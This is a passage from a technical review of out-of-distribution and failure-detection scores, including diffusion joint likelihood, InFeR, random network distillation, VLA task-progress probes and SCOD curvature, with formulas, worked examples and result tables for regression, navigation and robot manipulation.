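Raonić and colleagues also measured AUROC for separating large errors from small ones. In the regression tests, an error was large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on training examples. AUROC was 0.936 for waves, 0.992 and 0.999 for two fluid-flow tests, 0.992 for humidity forecasts, and 0.808 for outlining brain tumours. Using the bend of the diffusion path instead of the likelihood lowered the average from 0.945 to 0.927. When they retrained the regression network for waves with dropout,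 the joint score reached 0.955. Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout reached at most 0.642, and Rate-In, a variant that adapts the dropout rates when making predictions, reached at most 0.816.

The theoretical argument for the correlation is weaker than these results. If the average training loss is small, Markov's inequality limits how often the loss can be large, and this gives an upper bound on the loss that rises as p(x, ŷ) falls. But the bound holds with high probability only for pairs from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover the OOD inputs that matter most. The derivation also assumes that the density never exceeds 1, but the positive log-likelihoods in the table imply densities above 1. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic.

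Even where the limit holds, an input with a low likelihood may have a large error or a small one. In the wave test, the method flagged 10.5% of inputs whose errors were small and accepted 4.0% whose errors were large.

About 64 labelled examples from the new distribution are enough to fit a curve that converts the score into an estimated error. For one OOD wave, the estimate was 0.21 ± 0.02 and the actual error was 0.227. However, scores from different regression models aren't comparable. One network received higher likelihoods than two others but also made larger errors.

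The method's main drawback is that it needs a second model. For waves, the diffusion model had 22.2 million parameters and the regression network had 21.8 million. Scoring an input took between 0.02 and 0.21 seconds on one graphics card.

Adding the prediction doesn't always prevent the density failure. On CIFAR-10, Raonić and colleagues gave the diffusion model the predicted class as an extra image channel. House numbers still tended to get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, even though every label predicted for them was wrong. Filling the channel with labels drawn at random from the softmax probabilities removed this reversal, but the two sets of scores still overlapped. This remedy also needs a classification head. With brain scans, they had to add noise to the background during training. Without this noise, some of the highest likelihoods went to predictions that missed the tumour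 completely.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input x into a few numbers and then rebuilds it as r(x). After training on ID data, it should rebuild familiar inputs more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so −‖x − r(x)‖² can serve as a score. But images with less detail are also easier to rebuild, so a simple unfamiliar image can score higher than a detailed familiar one.

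Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, found both problems in robot navigation. They trained several detectors on 30 hours of driving along clear paths and tested them on 180 short trajectories, half of which ended in a sensor failure, a blocked path or a sudden obstacle close to the robot. Scores based on reconstruction error performed poorly on blocked paths with few visual features and gave false alarms on finely detailed textures.

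InFeR avoids pixels by scoring a compressed representation inside the policy, the network that chooses the robot's actions. It adds two small layers between the policy's image encoder and the layers that choose an action. These give a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for each compressed feature. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions while keeping the features close to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The distance from that Gaussian is

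KL = ½ Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − log σ_i²)

If two features each have variance 1, means of (0.5, 0) give a KL of 0.125 and means of (3, 0) give a KL of 4.5. A high KL indicates an OOD input, so the score is −KL.

A version of InFeR built on a policy called DECISION detected failures best, ahead of reconstruction error, a density model and random network distillation. Learning from actions may not be the main reason. DECISION also uses information from earlier images, which Wang and colleagues think helped this version outperform their other version of InFeR. An autoencoder trained only on images did better when they replaced its reconstruction error with the KL score. Learning from actions made a clearer difference in locating the cause of an alarm. In one example, InFeR highlighted a closed door, while the autoencoder highlighted the texture of the floor.

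InFeR requires retraining the policy from scratch on its original data. In two navigation tests, the retrained policy's success rate stayed at 90% in one and fell from 90% to 80% in the other.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two small networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to copy its outputs on ID data. The copy should be accurate for inputs like those it trained on and less accurate elsewhere. If g is the random network and f the copy, the score is

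S(x) = −‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The outputs of g mean nothing in themselves, but f can learn them without labels, so the method works with any kind of model.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) apply this to policies that learn from human demonstrations and generate short sequences of actions. Both networks take features from the policy's own image encoder as input, so the copy can learn from little data. They used 50 successful attempts for each simulated task and 10 for each real-robot task. They add up the copying errors over a short time window because a policy can often recover from a brief disturbance.

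A policy can sometimes handle unfamiliar observations, so detecting them isn't enough to predict failure. Römer and colleagues therefore also measure uncertainty about the next actions. They sample many action sequences for the same observation and calculate the entropy of those sequences. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may generate two very different but equally good plans.

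The method, FIPER, raises an alarm only if both the copying error and the action entropy are too high. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that trigger no alarm.

| Task | Copying error | Action entropy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
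| Folding a rope | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The copying error was the weaker of the two signals overall, and combining them helped noticeably only with the rope and the chair. A density model of the same features averaged 0.69, so random network distillation had no advantage in accuracy. But random network distillation warned earlier, on average after 18% of the maximum duration, compared with 35% for the density model.

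Requiring both signals greatly reduced false alarms. With the threshold that worked best for FIPER, it detected 91% of failures and raised an alarm in 35% of successful attempts. When either signal was enough, the method detected every failure but raised an alarm in 95% of successful attempts. Some of the successful attempts took place under deliberately changed conditions, but a robot that stopped in 35% of them would still be hard to use. Römer and colleagues also chose the window length and threshold type based on results from these same five tasks, so performance on a new task could be lower.

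### Reading progress from a robot model's features

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, by Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), reads a quantity relevant to the task from the features of a vision-language-action model (VLA), which receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied π0.5, a VLA fine-tuned on simulated tasks such as placing a fruit on a plate.

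1. Record the model's features during successful demonstrations, and label each moment with the fraction of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.
2. Train a linear probe to predict this fraction from the features. Its R² was 0.95, meaning that it explained 95% of the variation.
3. Estimate how long each task normally takes, E[T].
4. During a new attempt, compare the probe's reading τ with the fraction that should remain at time t, and raise an alarm if the difference is too large: V(t) = τ − (1 − t / E[T]).

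If a task normally takes 100 steps, 0.4 of the task should remain after 60 steps. A reading of 0.7 at that point gives V = 0.3 and suggests the robot is stuck. The OOD score is −V.

To test this, they added noise, blur, a colour shift or an obstruction to the camera images partway through an attempt. The table gives AUROC for whole attempts, with each attempt scored by its most extreme value. The two SAFE detectors are networks trained on labelled ID and OOD attempts, and were tested here on tasks or image changes absent from their training.

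| Score | Needs OOD examples | New tasks | New image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | No | 0.851 | 0.960 |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.917 | 0.894 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.838 | 0.857 |
| Mahalanobis | No | 0.719 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | No | 0.778 | – |

For individual decisions, the Mahalanobis score was slightly better than task progress on new tasks, at 0.859 versus 0.833. Task progress's advantage on whole attempts may come partly from elapsed time, because V rises with t even if the probe's reading stays the same. At step 150 of a task that normally takes 100 steps, V is 0.5 even if the probe indicates that the robot has finished. Römer and colleagues found that scores added up over a whole attempt detected failures mainly because failed attempts last longer. A comparison with a score that uses only elapsed time would show how much the features contribute.

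The probe also barely responds to the robot's instructions. Its reading hardly changed when the instruction named a different fruit, so it would not flag a robot that picked up the wrong fruit at a normal pace. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a second probe to respond to the instruction, but its R² was only 0.33. Their experiments cover one family of models in simulation.

### Curvature

Curvature-based scores measure how much a prediction could change without making the model fit its training data worse. If it could change a lot, the training data do not determine the prediction, and the input is probably unfamiliar. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone proposed one such score, SCOD, in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021). This kind of curvature is unrelated to the bending of a diffusion model's path.

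The model has to define a likelihood for its output, but this needn't involve classes. A regression network trained with squared error, for example, implicitly predicts a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ². Let g(x) be the gradient of its prediction with respect to the weights. The Fisher information

F(x) = g(x) g(x)ᵀ / σ²

measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the weights change slightly. Adding up F over the training inputs gives a matrix F_D that shows which changes to the weights would alter the training predictions. A simple form of the score is

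S(x) = −trace(F(x) (F_D + λI)⁻¹)

where λ is a small positive constant. Suppose the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, σ² and λ are 1, and all 100 training inputs are (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The gradient is then x itself, and F_D has 100 and 0 on its diagonal. The score is −1/101, or about −0.01, for the input (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), because the training data contain no information about w₂.

For a linear last layer, the gradient with respect to that layer's weights is h(x), so a score that uses only those weights is a regularized Mahalanobis distance from the origin, without class means. The full score also includes the earlier layers, but for a network with 10 million weights it would need a matrix with 10¹⁴ entries. SCOD approximates this matrix by keeping only the directions that most affect the training predictions.

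The formula requires an output likelihood. Römer and colleagues note that this likelihood is unknown for diffusion-based policies, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

### Comparing the substitutes

| Score | Extra training | Data required | Effect of changes irrelevant to the task | Range of evidence or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input density | Density model | Training inputs | Large; contrast and background matter | Images, fluid flow, navigation |
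| Joint likelihood | Diffusion model | Training inputs and targets | Smaller, but background can still matter | Regression, segmentation, image classification |
| Reconstruction error | Autoencoder | Training inputs | Large; texture matters | Navigation |
| InFeR | Whole policy | Training inputs and actions | Smaller in navigation | Two navigation policies |
| Random network distillation | Small network | Normal inputs | Depends on the encoder | Navigation, five manipulation tasks |
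| Task progress | Linear probe | Timed successful attempts | Small if the reading stays accurate | Simulated manipulation, one model family |
| Curvature | None | Training inputs | Small if the gradient stays the same | Any output likelihood, in principle |

Random network distillation and task progress can use recordings made after training, which helps if the model's developer hasn't released the original data. TAPUDD, which also works without classes, needs the training features but no further training. Ensembles need neither classes nor stored data, but they require several trained models.

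### Task-aware and task-agnostic detection

A task-aware score is meant to react to changes that affect the output, while a task-agnostic score reacts to any unfamiliar input. The main argument for task awareness is that many unfamiliar inputs cause no harm. In many of Yu and colleagues' tests with crystals, for example, the average error was no higher on the excluded materials. Römer and colleagues found that some robot attempts succeeded under altered conditions, and stopping these would only waste time.

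Models can also make bad predictions on familiar inputs. The fluid-flow model made large errors on sine waves even though it had trained on them. The input likelihood was high, which correctly reflected that these flows were familiar but gave no warning of the errors. Raonić and colleagues call this a failure of OOD detection because they judge a detector by prediction errors. Under the usual definition, which depends on where an input came from, flagging the sine waves would be a mistake. AUROC values from the two kinds of test therefore aren't comparable.

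The case for task-agnostic detection is strongest when someone must show that a system is safe. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims hold only within an operational design domain, the conditions for which developers have assessed the system. Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for Europe that encounters a Chinese sign. The detector might happen to interpret the sign correctly, but the safety evidence doesn't cover it. An operator would want to know that the vehicle has left its domain even if every prediction so far has been right.

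Task-aware scores can also share the model's weaknesses. If a network hasn't learned the difference between cats and dogs, a detector that uses its features is unlikely to flag a dog. A separate density model might capture that difference, and it can serve several networks that receive the same inputs. But a joint likelihood needs a new diffusion model whenever the quantity to predict changes.

An operator with the resources to run two diffusion models could calculate log p(x) and log p(x, ŷ) separately. A low input likelihood would suggest that the system has left familiar conditions and might need to be stopped. A high input likelihood with a low joint likelihood, as with the sine waves, would suggest that the input is familiar but the prediction is unreliable, which might only require a slower and more accurate calculation.
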